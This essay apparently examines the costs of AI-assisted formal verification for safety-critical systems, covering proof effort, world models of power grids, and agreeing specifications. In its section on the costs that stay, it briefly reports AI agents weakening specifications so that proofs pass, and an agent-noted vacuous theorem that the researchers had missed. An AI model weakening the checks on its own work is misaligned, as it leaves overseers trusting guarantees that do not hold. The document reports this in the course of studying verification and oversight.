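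Most of those repairs were mechanical, so they aren't comparable with the person-year that seL4's new feature took. The closest match is an update that added a check to the code and therefore changed a specification. It took 12.2 hours of agent time, the longest of the 25, but all 25 together took only 1.8% of the agents' time on the project. If this carries over to controllers, the work of maintaining a proof would be a much smaller objection than it was ten years ago.

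AI also changes which proofs are worth attempting. Ebner's proof is about 75 times as long as the code, a ratio he calls impractical for people but manageable for agents. Nobody has to read those lines, because the checker verifies them.

### The costs that stay

Someone still has to read the statement being proved. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions that the researchers wrote with their agents, plus about 21,000 lines of the official model of the processor. That is far fewer than 1.27 million lines, but a mistake in them could make the proof worthless without the checker detecting it.

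The project nearly made such a mistake. Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. The agent replied that the proof about recovering files after a power failure was vacuous. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it guaranteed nothing about files a user had saved. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which neither researcher had read in full. Earlier, agents had sometimes weakened a specification to make the proof easier, so the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and told agents which ones they could change.

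Other projects have postponed human review of the formal statements. *EconCSLib* (2026) used AI to translate 13 economics papers into Lean, and the checker accepted the proofs. But a person who knows Lean must still finish confirming that each formal statement matches its paper, a step the project describes as expensive. In the meantime, the project relies partly on another AI model to judge the match.

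People also have to show that the formal model matches the machine. In the original seL4 proof, Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct, though the team later no longer had to assume this of the compiler. When other researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found bugs even in CompCert, both in a part that Leroy hadn't verified and in the model of the hardware.

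Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model with an emulator and two processor designs, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, their model disk handled requests in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them, so they had to change both the model and the proofs. They also found a bug in the official processor model. A software project at least starts with a processor model that experts have written and tested, but a factory usually has no comparable model.

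A flaw in a proof checker can make it accept a false proof. ARIA expects AI systems that search hard for proofs to find such flaws, so it is willing to pay for proofs about proof checkers.

### Does proof escape the verification bottleneck?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that, for tasks in general, automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Verifying the results gets cheaper much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. AI systems can therefore do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check, which the economists call the measurability gap. Companies still have a reason to deploy unchecked work, since they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

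They point out that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produce things a person can check in seconds. The results of longer and riskier tasks can't be checked as easily. They think using AI to check AI makes matters worse, because both systems may have the same blind spots.

A proof checker is an exception to part of this argument. It is a fixed program that learns nothing, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof, and it gets cheaper to run as computing gets cheaper. Checking the whole xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. How much a person has to read depends on the length of the statement being proved, which can stay the same however long the proof gets.

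This exception does not cover the statement being proved. Using an AI model to judge whether a formal sentence matches an economics paper is the kind of check that Catalini, Hui and Wu warn about, since the model may misread the paper in the same way as the AI that translated it. Proof therefore helps most where the statement is much shorter than the thing it describes, as with a compiler. It helps less where people disagree about the requirement or where most of the work is in building the formal model. Dalrymple's programme acknowledges this in its second thesis, under which it funds tools that help people audit specifications and assumptions as proofs get larger.

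The supply of people who can do this reading may also shrink. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that experts learn by doing routine work, so automating it removes the way new experts train. If agents write the proofs, fewer people may learn to spot a vacuous theorem. Catalini, Hui and Wu's argument comes from a theoretical model, however, and they don't measure how quickly verification costs are changing. Judging by the xv6 figures, these costs can fall quite fast, at least for software.

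### ARIA's test

In May 2026, ARIA launched a £20m call for a more demanding test of whether AI-assisted formal methods can make highly assured cyber defence practical at scale. It offered three to six teams about £2.5m to £3.5m each to build and verify software that people could use in practice. One suggested target is the part that handles messages from strangers in an SSH server, the standard tool for remote access to computers.

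Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and prove a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the result and choosing a harder target. The attackers can watch the work throughout, but they have only one week to attack, compared with the six that DARPA allowed, and they have to divide their attention between several teams.

ARIA expects teams of two to four people, each spending an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles, that is up to £1.4m per team, or about half of a typical budget. Spending on this scale would be better evidence of the price of an industrial proof than the MIT subscriptions are, especially if teams published their costs. ARIA requires them to publish their specifications and proofs.

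In the call, ARIA also values a robust solution to cyber defence at a trillion pounds a year or more, based on the 30–40% of worldwide cybercrime losses that it attributes to attacks on code alone. Like its figure for the cost of balancing the grid, this is the size of the whole problem, and it leaves out the cost of replacing the world's software.

ARIA planned to notify successful applicants by 31 July 2026 and start projects on 1 September. In mid-November, ARIA was still promising on the web page for Dalrymple's programme to name the winners "in the coming months", and had published no results. It had also opened a rolling round for more teams, with applications due by 31 October and decisions on 30 November, according to *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA may fund nobody in a given round.

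## What does it cost to model a physical operation formally?

AI has made proofs so much cheaper that the world model may now be the largest cost. The operator of a grid or factory starts with drawings, manuals and settings that several companies hold. Someone has to turn these into equations, with bounds that hold in the real plant.

### From boundary to upkeep

Batteries that relieve an overloaded power line within seconds of a fault could let Britain's system operator load its lines more heavily. To describe this service formally, modellers first decide what to include. They model the line, the batteries and the links that carry instructions, and treat the weather and neighbouring grids only as disturbances of limited size.

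They then write the dynamics, the equations for how each part changes over time. The hardest part to describe is the inverter, the device that connects a battery, solar farm or wind turbine to the grid. Its software controls how the plant reacts to a fault, and usually only the manufacturer knows that software in detail. The plant's owner supplies the parameters, such as the voltage at which the inverter switches to emergency behaviour.

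Ordinary simulations can use best estimates, but a formal model needs ranges that always contain the real behaviour. In a simulation, a battery might respond in 0.2 seconds, whereas the formal model needs an upper limit that holds every time, say half a second. The modellers then validate the model against recordings of real faults, and repeat the affected steps whenever the equipment changes.

| Step | Who does it on a grid | Evidence on time |
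|---|---|---|
| Choose the boundary | Grid operator, with the regulator | ARIA's pilots had about a year for this and a first draft of the model |
| Write the dynamics | Equipment manufacturers | American rules for the most detailed models have been in development since 2022 |
| Estimate the parameters | Plant owners, with manufacturers and consultants | About five months to report settings that already existed |
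| Bound what is unknown | Modellers and safety engineers | Up to several years of data for rare errors |
| Validate against data | Grid planners | At least once every 24 months |
| Update after a change | Plant owner, then grid planner | Up to 180 days to report it, and 90 more for a reply |

PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves Solar-Wind Modeling Rules to Prevent Blackouts* summarises the new American standard that sets the 24-month rule. Williams's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, a note from the Texas reliability body, is the source for the 90 days that planners have to reply. Under the older standards, the model on file could therefore lag behind the plant for about nine months, which is too long for a controller that needs a new certificate every week.

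Few projects publish the cost of a model by itself. The budget for ARIA's pilots works out at about £540,000 per team, which is probably the closest available figure for the cost of a first formal model. Digital twins, simulations that engineers keep in step with a real system, can cost far more. TwinEU, a three-year project to link digital twins of Europe's electricity grids, has some 75 partners and about €20m in European Union funding. The first phase of Destination Earth, the European Commission's digital twin of the planet's weather and climate, cost about €150m. Both projects aim for accurate predictions, so bounds that a proof could rely on would cost extra.

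Validating a model also costs money. The US Department of Energy estimated that engineers saved the owner of one nuclear plant between $100,000 and $700,000 by using recorded grid disturbances to correct the plant's model instead of shutting the plant down for tests.

### How much data a bound needs

In the cold store, the guarantee assumed a one-in-100,000 chance that the model is wrong in any ten-minute step. To support that figure from measurements alone, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 300,000 steps, or 5.7 years of records, without a breach of the bounds.

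A chain of 200 similar warehouses could collect as many steps in ten days. But ten days of data from January would be little help in modelling a heatwave, and neighbouring steps resemble one another, so collection would need to take longer. Engineers can shorten it by calculating a limit on how fast a room warms, without waiting for the worst day, because heat enters only through the walls, the door and whatever people bring in. Dalrymple's preference for fields with settled science therefore also saves money. It is harder to calculate such a limit for an inverter, because its reaction depends on settings that someone typed in.

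### Wrong models of solar, wind and battery plants

In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused faults on nearby power lines, and the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar power. Many inverters had shut down because they wrongly detected a dangerous fall in frequency when the faults disturbed the voltage.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, has since analysed ten large events of this kind. NERC (2025) put the combined unexpected loss of output at nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024, and named poor modelling and study practices as contributing causes. Planners had not predicted the events, and NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) reports that the organisation's own studies couldn't reproduce them afterwards.

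In June 2024, NERC asked plant owners for their settings and models. So few replied that it moved the deadline from September to November. Many owners couldn't fill in the form without help, and some left the whole job to manufacturers or consultants. For 150 plants, NERC compared the settings owners reported from the field with two models of each plant, the one the owner had submitted and the one in the model of the whole interconnected grid.

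| Setting | Field setting matches owner's model file | Field setting matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of its response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of its response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Low frequency at which it starts to respond | 42% | 35% |
| High frequency at which it starts to respond | 40% | 33% |
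| Low voltage at which it enters fault mode | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage at which it enters fault mode | 52% | 37% |

For the voltage at which a plant changes its behaviour in a fault, the grid-wide model matched the field value at barely a quarter of plants. A mismatch doesn't by itself make a plant dangerous. Some differences may be small, and some errors may be in the owners' reports, which NERC relied on. But a proof takes the number in the model as given, whether or not it matches the plant.

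The April edition of ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), from the Texas grid operator, traced the problems in four 2024 disturbances in western North America to settings and firmware resets, and found no fundamental limits in the equipment. Firmware is a device's built-in software, and NERC warns that an update can return control settings to factory values. After such a reset, a plant's certificate would no longer describe the plant, perhaps without anyone knowing.

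A bound that is conservative for one party can also harm another. About two-thirds of the protection settings in NERC's survey were tighter than the inverters needed. Setting a plant to disconnect early protects its equipment, but the grid loses the plant's output just when the grid is in trouble.

Regulators have responded slowly. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered new standards in October 2023, seven years after the Californian fire. NERC's petitions, summarised in the Federal Register (2026), had to include official definitions of "model validation" and "model verification". FERC approved the standards on checking models in February 2026. The July edition of ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) reported that the standard for detailed simulation models was still in development.

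While drafting the rules, NERC decided against requiring standard benchmark cases for models. Its *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025) explains that such cases test only the modeled plant and don't establish whether the model is accurate. A formal proof also applies only to the model and doesn't show that the model matches the real plant.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts took almost 11 months to finish the official inquiry.

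ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators that convened the panel, blames a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, rapid falls in output, and generators that disconnected. Reactive power is the part of the flow on a grid that mainly raises or lowers voltage. Plants can absorb it to lower a high voltage, but Spain had too little absorption when it was needed.

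Spain's government concluded in June 2025, after its inquiry into the April blackout, that conventional power stations scheduled to control voltage had absorbed less reactive power than required, and that some plants had disconnected when they should have stayed on. The power companies disputed who was to blame. Whoever was at fault, a world model that assumed every plant met its obligations would have been wrong that day, and any guarantee built on it would have failed.

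The panel also found that inverters on small solar installations disconnected because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that this can happen even when the voltage on the transmission grid is within acceptable limits. A monitor that compared only transmission voltages with the model could have raised no alarm while these installations were disconnecting. The modellers would have needed to include the installations in the model, or at least to bound how many could disconnect at once.

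UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that neither too much renewable energy nor too little inertia caused the collapse, although public debate concentrated on both. Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency. Anyone who had modelled frequency in detail and voltage crudely would have spent the money on the wrong part of the model.

### What caution costs

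A modeller can always make a bound true by making it wide enough. In an invented example, an operator has 500 MW of batteries that should respond within seconds of a fault. If the world model guarantees that at least 90% of them respond, the operator can send 450 MW more down a transmission line. If the line is full for 1,000 hours a year and relieving the congestion costs £129 per MWh (Britain's average for 2024), the extra capacity saves £58m a year.

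| Share of batteries certain to respond | Extra power on the line | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 MW | £58m |
| 70% | 350 MW | £45m |
| 50% | 250 MW | £32m |
| 0% | none | none |

Only the bound in the last row needs no evidence about the batteries, and with that bound the controller is worth nothing. Each extra ten percentage points of certainty is worth about £6.5m a year, so this operator could afford a lot of testing.

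Testing gives strong evidence only if batteries fail independently. If they do, and 59 randomly chosen units all respond, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the fleet would. But one faulty firmware update can disable every unit from the same manufacturer on the same night. If the largest manufacturer supplies 30% of the batteries, the model has to allow for losing all of them, and the lower bound on the share that would respond falls to 70%, however many units have passed. The operator could raise the bound by buying from more suppliers or updating a few units at a time. Those measures also cost money, but they limit how many batteries can fail at once, whereas a more optimistic assumption would raise the bound without making the fleet more reliable.

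### Dickson and Ammann

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach for the near future. A proof applies to symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules to translate into symbols. Modellers would also need detailed data on the system's starting state, which they usually can't measure. He expects guarantees to cover at best rough approximations of the world over short periods.

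His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked the landing computer's design, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The American survey supports this, since many owners couldn't readily describe their own machines.

Nora Ammann, who later took over Dalrymple's programme, replied in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that no model matches the world exactly, and proposes using a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't. For example, a model used only to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. It also doesn't need complete starting data, because it can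 compute outcomes from a range of possible starting states.

She also limits where the approach should be used, much as Dalrymple does, and names electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as good fits. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. To handle errors in the model, she relies on the same combination of monitor and backup controller. With a recoverable backup, the proof for the advanced controller only has to cover the next couple of steps, so short guarantees can still be useful.

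One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its engineers found the soft rubber of the bat hard to simulate, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most of the people it was meant to play. She concedes that the approximation has no certified error bound. The example supports her claim that simple models can be good enough to act on, but it gives little evidence about whether they can be good enough for proofs.

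Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape, replied to her post. He thinks it is laughable to claim that such overapproximations can be both sound and useful. He likes monitoring, but asks why anyone would need it if they really had a guarantee. He also sees advocates citing well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Above all, he wants a demonstration.

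The two sides are far apart on biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological modelling some proposals call for would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a cruder test for viruses that checks whether any viral protein could get the virus into a human cell. She accepts that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, would go further and let a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. That needs almost no biology, but it would block every new sequence until the board approved it.

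Hatfield-Dodds's objection to monitoring is the weakest of his points. A guarantee that depends on a model is still worth having, and a monitor checks whether the model still holds. But the backup has to work when the model has failed. In a collapse that takes 90 seconds, a backup that relies on the same wrong descriptions of the plants would fail along with the main controller.

On grids, the evidence favours Ammann on the science and Dickson on the practice. Inverters are manufactured devices, and most of the errors regulators traced came from settings and record-keeping, which money and discipline can fix. But according to NERC, owners had ignored years of voluntary recommendations. Dickson's pessimism seems much better justified for living cells than for batteries.

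### Cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider?

Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that Dalrymple considered a full world model one of humanity's most significant science projects, but less costly than the Large Hadron Collider. His original plan called for this model to be detailed enough that an AI that behaved safely inside it would also behave safely in reality. CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the cost of building the accelerator at about 4.6bn Swiss francs, or roughly 6bn with CERN's share of the detectors and computing.

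There is little support for this. Kolly and Segerie do not break down the cost. They cite Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims as evidence that people can already build detailed artificial worlds, and they think AI could extract most of the remaining knowledge from about two million scientific papers. But a flight simulator only has to convince a player, and papers rarely record the settings of a particular plant.

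Commenters on their account were sceptical. One with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days. Dalrymple's plan allowed simpler models at larger scales, so he wouldn't have needed to simulate every object this way, but somebody would have had to show that each simpler model was sound. One of the account's two authors later reviewed the plan and regretted that after two years nobody had built even a small prototype, such as a verified player for a video game.

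The claim is easier to defend for a collection of narrow models. Five billion pounds would pay for more than 9,000 projects the size of ARIA's pilots, enough to model many grids, warehouses and bioreactors. But the pilot funding covered only first drafts, and unlike CERN's tunnel, the models would need updating whenever a supplier changes its firmware.

### What AI can speed up

Ammann expects AI assistants to help with formal modelling as they have with programming. They could draft equations, suggest edits and produce counterexamples that expose a missing assumption, while people audit the result. Dickson doubts that this will help enough, because AI progress in proving theorems doesn't carry over to modelling and specification, where he thinks most of the difficulty is.

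In 2026, the xv6 project showed that AI can write very long formal proofs about a machine whose rules experts had already formalised. The main public claims about modelling physical operations, however, come from a company selling a platform for it. HASH, which led the SAILS pilot, says its platform lets companies build detailed process models quickly with AI help, but its announcement gives no hours, costs or error rates.

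Some of the grid's problems look well suited to automation. A program can easily compare an owner's settings with the model file. In 2023, NERC's *Summary Response to Comment Themes for MOD-026-2 Draft 3* described tools in development that would run both kinds of plant model through the same series of disturbances and compare the results. These jobs don't need advanced AI, but they do depend on the real settings, which many owners didn't have readily available.

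Suppose the invented company with a £500m operating bill spends £9m of its £15m up-front cost on the model, with £3m for writing it and £6m for measuring the plant, testing and agreeing the boundary. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 90%, the up-front cost falls by £2.7m, and the saving the company needs to break even falls from 0.59% of its operating bill to about 0.52%. That is a useful gain, but measuring, testing and agreeing the boundary would then make up nearly all of the model's cost.

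### Who pays for a shared library?

Reuse could also cut the measuring. NERC found that five manufacturers supplied 83% of the capacity in its survey, so a library describing their products with tested bounds would cover most of the fleet. If the library also halved the invented company's £6m measuring cost, the company's break-even saving would fall to about 0.44%.

Industry bodies have already approved standard models for solar, wind and battery plants, which form a kind of library that planners use to build the model of the whole grid. Owners don't have to write their own equations, but the standard models don't include each owner's settings, where most of the mismatches were. Detailed studies also need the manufacturer's own model, and RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7% of owners submit both kinds. A new library would need better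 equations and a record of each installed unit, with its firmware version and current settings.

An openly published model is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep non-payers out. Suppose a library of such models costs £12m and saves each of 30 companies £3m. Together they gain £90m, but a company that paid for the library alone would lose £9m. Five companies could share the cost and come out ahead, but each would gain more if five others paid instead. Manufacturers have another reason to hold back, because a precise model of an inverter reveals how its control software works.

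A public good may also go unprovided when one party pays and another benefits. A solar farm's owner pays to check the farm's model, but most of the benefit goes to the grid operator and its customers. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from the North American regional reliability body MRO, attributes many modelling problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. Britain's system operator has less trouble with free-riders because it is the only buyer of a national balancing model, but it still depends on thousands of owners for the data.

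Governments can require contributions, as FERC now does, or pay for the library. Dalrymple's programme pays for part of it. In 2026 it moved £18m it had reserved for training AI models into modelling and proof tools, and it publishes that work openly by default. It plans a common language in which engineers can combine models of software, physics and random events, so that one team's battery model could fit into another's grid model. The application projects may keep their models private, though those models would contain much of the plant-specific knowledge that a second operator would want.

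Funding ends when the programme closes at the end of 2027. The programme lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance of the shared tools as open questions. Maintenance may be the most expensive of these. Inverter manufacturers will keep releasing firmware, and if one entry in a library of battery models goes out of date, every certificate that relies on it immediately stops being valid.

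## What does it cost to agree on a specification?

Before a grid operator can finish a proof, it needs regulators, customers and neighbours to say how often the grid may fail and who should lose power when it does. A good model can predict when the grid will fail, but these requirements depend on what people want. The operator has to find that out, write it down precisely and settle the conflicts between them.

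### One grid, three jobs

A learned controller might decide how heavily to load each line in a regional grid. Heavier loading lowers bills but makes a blackout more likely. If a fault leaves too little power for every district, the controller also chooses which one to disconnect first.

Setting a limit on blackouts requires knowing how much people mind them. In 2013 the British government and Ofgem used a survey by the consultancy London Economics, which asked households and small firms how much money they would accept to go without power. The result was about £17,000 per MWh. A megawatt of spare generating capacity cost about £47,000 a year, so it was worth having only if it would prevent at least about 2.8 hours of shortage a year (47,000 ÷ 17,000). The government set its standard at three hours a year. If people had asked for twice as much money, the same calculation would have given about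 1.4 hours.

Even "three hours a year" needs careful wording. The standard is an average over many possible years, so a grid that fell short for 30 hours in one winter and for none in the next nine would meet it. A request to protect vulnerable people is harder to specify. The controller can disconnect only whole circuits, so someone has to decide whether one person on home dialysis is enough to keep a street of 400 homes connected, and who updates the list of protected circuits when that person moves.

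Even if everyone accepted the three hours and the list, people would still disagree about who goes first. In Britain, relays disconnect blocks of customers in a fixed order when the grid's frequency falls too far. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of two large generators, they cut off about 1.1 million customers, including Newcastle Airport. A learned controller could take account of who needs power most on the day, but people would first have to agree on how to compare customers' needs. Interviews like the 80 or more that HASH held for Dalrymple's programme can reveal such disagreements but can't resolve them.

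### What "one in 10,000" leaves open

The original version of Dalrymple's thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), contains an example of a safety specification as a formula. In slightly simpler notation:

P(for some v in V: Harmed(v) with AIController, and not Harmed(v) with DoNothing) < 10⁻⁴

V is the set of people whose harm counts. The world model draws a value for every unknown, such as the weather and equipment faults, and runs the same draw twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The AI must harm someone in V who would otherwise have been unharmed in no draws or in fewer than one in 10,000.

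V could contain only the grid's customers, or also repair crews and people in the next country. A larger V makes the specification stricter, because the formula limits the chance that the AI harms anyone in V. If V holds a million people whose risks are independent, the formula allows each a risk of only about one in ten billion, but it allows each nearly one in 10,000 if one blackout would harm them all. The formula also treats harm to one person the same as harm to a million. Somebody has to define harm too, and if an hour without power counts, probably no grid controller could meet the specification.

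The comparison with doing nothing works badly for a grid. If doing nothing literally means sending no instructions, a grid that depended on the AI would soon collapse. Nearly everyone would lose power in that case, so almost any blackout the AI caused would count as acceptable under the formula.

Comparing the AI with the existing control room makes more sense but creates a different problem. Suppose that in a storm the control room would disconnect 100,000 homes in one district, and the AI instead disconnects 10,000 in another. The formula counts this as harm because those 10,000 homes would have kept their power, and it does not subtract the 100,000 that the AI spared. Such a specification protects each person from being made worse off, and it would stop the AI from changing the order of disconnection except in very rare cases. Some people would want that protection, while others would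 rather limit the total harm.

The formula also doesn't include a time period. A risk of one in 10,000 per day gives about a 67% chance of at least one such harm over 30 years, while the same risk per year gives a 0.3% chance.

In his August 2024 revision, Dalrymple cited work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and colleagues on quantifying harm, which could help distinguish small harms from large ones. He also cited a decision rule based on regret, the gap between an action's result and the best result available. Someone would still have to choose the scale of harm and the people it covers. The 2026 thesis of Dalrymple's programme still uses a comparison with doing nothing as its example.

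### How long earlier agreements took

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already ran. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those others impose on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that Starr also recognised that the risk people accept depends on how they perceive it. According to the paper, society has not agreed on a threshold of acceptable risk for AI, and promoters of AI have used arguments about an arms race in its place.

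Regulators and industries have agreed on thresholds elsewhere, usually over many years.

| Agreement | Work began | Result | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared American and European rules on catastrophic failures in airliners | 1996 | 2003 in Europe, 2024 in the United States | Regulators and aircraft makers |
| Tolerable risk from British nuclear plants | 1983 | 1988 | A public inquiry, then the safety regulator |
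| Safety level for automated vehicles in Britain | 2018 | Act of Parliament in 2024, full system planned for late 2027 | Law reform bodies, Parliament, industry and road users |
| European grid code for new generators | 2011 | In force from 2016, applied from 2019 | Grid operators, regulators and national governments |

Regulators want each catastrophic failure in an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 different system failures could destroy an aircraft and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. They acknowledge in their guidance that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. American rules had required such failures to be "extremely improbable" since 1970, but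 the official guidance did not include the number until 1982. The later work to align American and European rules took another 28 years.

The British nuclear figure came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, whose inspector asked the safety regulator to state what risk it would tolerate. In 1988 the regulator proposed that a member of the public should face a risk of death of at most one in 10,000 per year from any large industrial plant. Dalrymple's example uses the same number, but the regulator's limit is for one person in one year. The regulator later added that an accident killing 50 people or more should happen less than once in 5,000 years. Engineers draw such limits as F-N curves, which plot the number of deaths against how often accidents at least that deadly may happen. In its 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple's programme asked for ways to find out which curves society would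 accept for AI. A curve would distinguish an accident with one victim from an accident with a million, which the formula does not.

For automated vehicles, the law reform bodies ran three consultations and then recommended that ministers choose the safety level, because they saw it as a political decision. The Act requires the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025 the government was still collecting views on what that standard should mean in detail. The European grid code covers technical matters, such as how long a power plant must stay connected during a fault, but it still left many values for each country to choose.

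Most operators should expect to reach agreement faster than in these cases, where each agreement covered a whole industry or several countries. A cold store needs little more than the existing food rules. But a grid controller that changed who loses power would probably need a process like these. If the company in the earlier example paid for its model and proof and then waited seven years for agreement, with retirement still due in year ten, it would lose about £7.3m overall, so it would do better to agree on the specification first.

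### Asking people, and asking them with AI

Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned, gives an idea of what careful consultation costs. In 2020, 108 members of the public spent six weekends discussing how Britain should reach net zero emissions, at a cost of about £520,000. Engineers would still have had to turn their recommendations into numbers.

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do some of the mediator's work. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group, the members criticised it, and the model then revised it. Participants preferred the model's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together afterwards. The mediators weren't professionals, and a statement that a group can endorse may be vague where a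 specification has to be exact. Still, the method could make early rounds of consultation much cheaper.

Dalrymple's programme set aside £3.4m for research of this kind, with projects lasting up to 18 months, and another £1m for later studies of how verified systems affect society. It chose six teams, an average of about £570,000 each. One team works on producing specifications through group deliberation, and another, led by Markus Brill, on combining people's safety preferences. The money pays for developing methods, and an operator would have to pay separately to use them.

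AI can also help turn what people have agreed they want into a formal statement. Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that this can't be fully automatic, because what people want exists only in informal language and no algorithm can guarantee that the formal version matches it. His position paper *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) collects evidence on how far tools can narrow the gap between the two.

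One such tool, TiCoder, generates several programs from the same request, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, it used benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped to build the tool. But the same method should work for a grid. A program could find a fault that two draft specifications handle differently and show the regulator both outcomes, and the regulator could say which one it meant without reading a formula.

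Experts also miss gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the flaw by altering the correct outputs of test cases and seeing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. A grid specification could easily have the same gap. If it requires only that every disconnected circuit come from an approved list, a controller that disconnects nothing satisfies it even if the grid collapses.

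### Two districts strike a bargain

Once people's wishes are clear, a bargaining solution, which is a rule for choosing one deal from all the possible ones, can help settle the conflicts between them. John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. For each possible deal, it multiplies together how much each side would gain compared with having no deal, and it chooses the deal with the largest product.

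In an invented example, two districts, Harbour and Hill, are deciding whether to let the controller load their lines more heavily. Each would save £6m a year on bills, but the controller would have to disconnect one district or the other for ten extra hours a year. An hour without power costs Harbour £1m, because it has a port and several factories, and costs Hill £0.4m. Without a deal, nothing changes for either district.

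If Harbour takes x of the ten hours, it gains 6 − x and Hill gains 6 − 0.4(10 − x), which is 2 + 0.4x. The product of their gains, (6 − x)(2 + 0.4x), is largest at x = 0.5. Other reasonable rules for dividing the hours give very different answers.

| Rule | Harbour's hours | Hill's hours | Harbour's gain | Hill's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 0 | 10 | £6.0m | £2.0m |
| Nash bargaining | 0.5 | 9.5 | £5.5m | £2.2m |
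| Equal gains | 2.9 | 7.1 | £3.1m | £3.1m |
| Equal hours | 5 | 5 | £1.0m | £4.0m |

If the districts can pay each other, they can do better than equal gains. Hill takes all ten hours, Harbour pays it £2m a year, and each gains £4m. Nash's rule also gives this deal once payments are possible. A specification that fixed the order of disconnection without allowing for compensation would waste some of the value.

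Nash's rule has the advantage that nobody has to compare one side's happiness with the other's, because multiplying all of one side's gains by ten doesn't change the chosen deal. But applying it requires knowing how each side values every possible deal and what each would get without one.

Each side's outage costs and fallback are hard to find out. If Hill claims that an hour without power costs it £0.55m, the rule gives Harbour about 2.5 hours, and Hill's true gain rises from £2.2m to £3.0m. If instead Hill could save £1m a year by other means without a deal, its hours would fall to 8.25 and its gain would rise to £2.7m. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the operator may have to pay for metering and surveys to check the claims. In 2026, Dalrymple's programme still listed bargaining with partial information among its open problems.

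### More than two parties

A real grid serves thousands of groups, and a majority could vote to impose every blackout on the same minority. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which options a group as a whole consents to. The rules would exclude an option if too few people support it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

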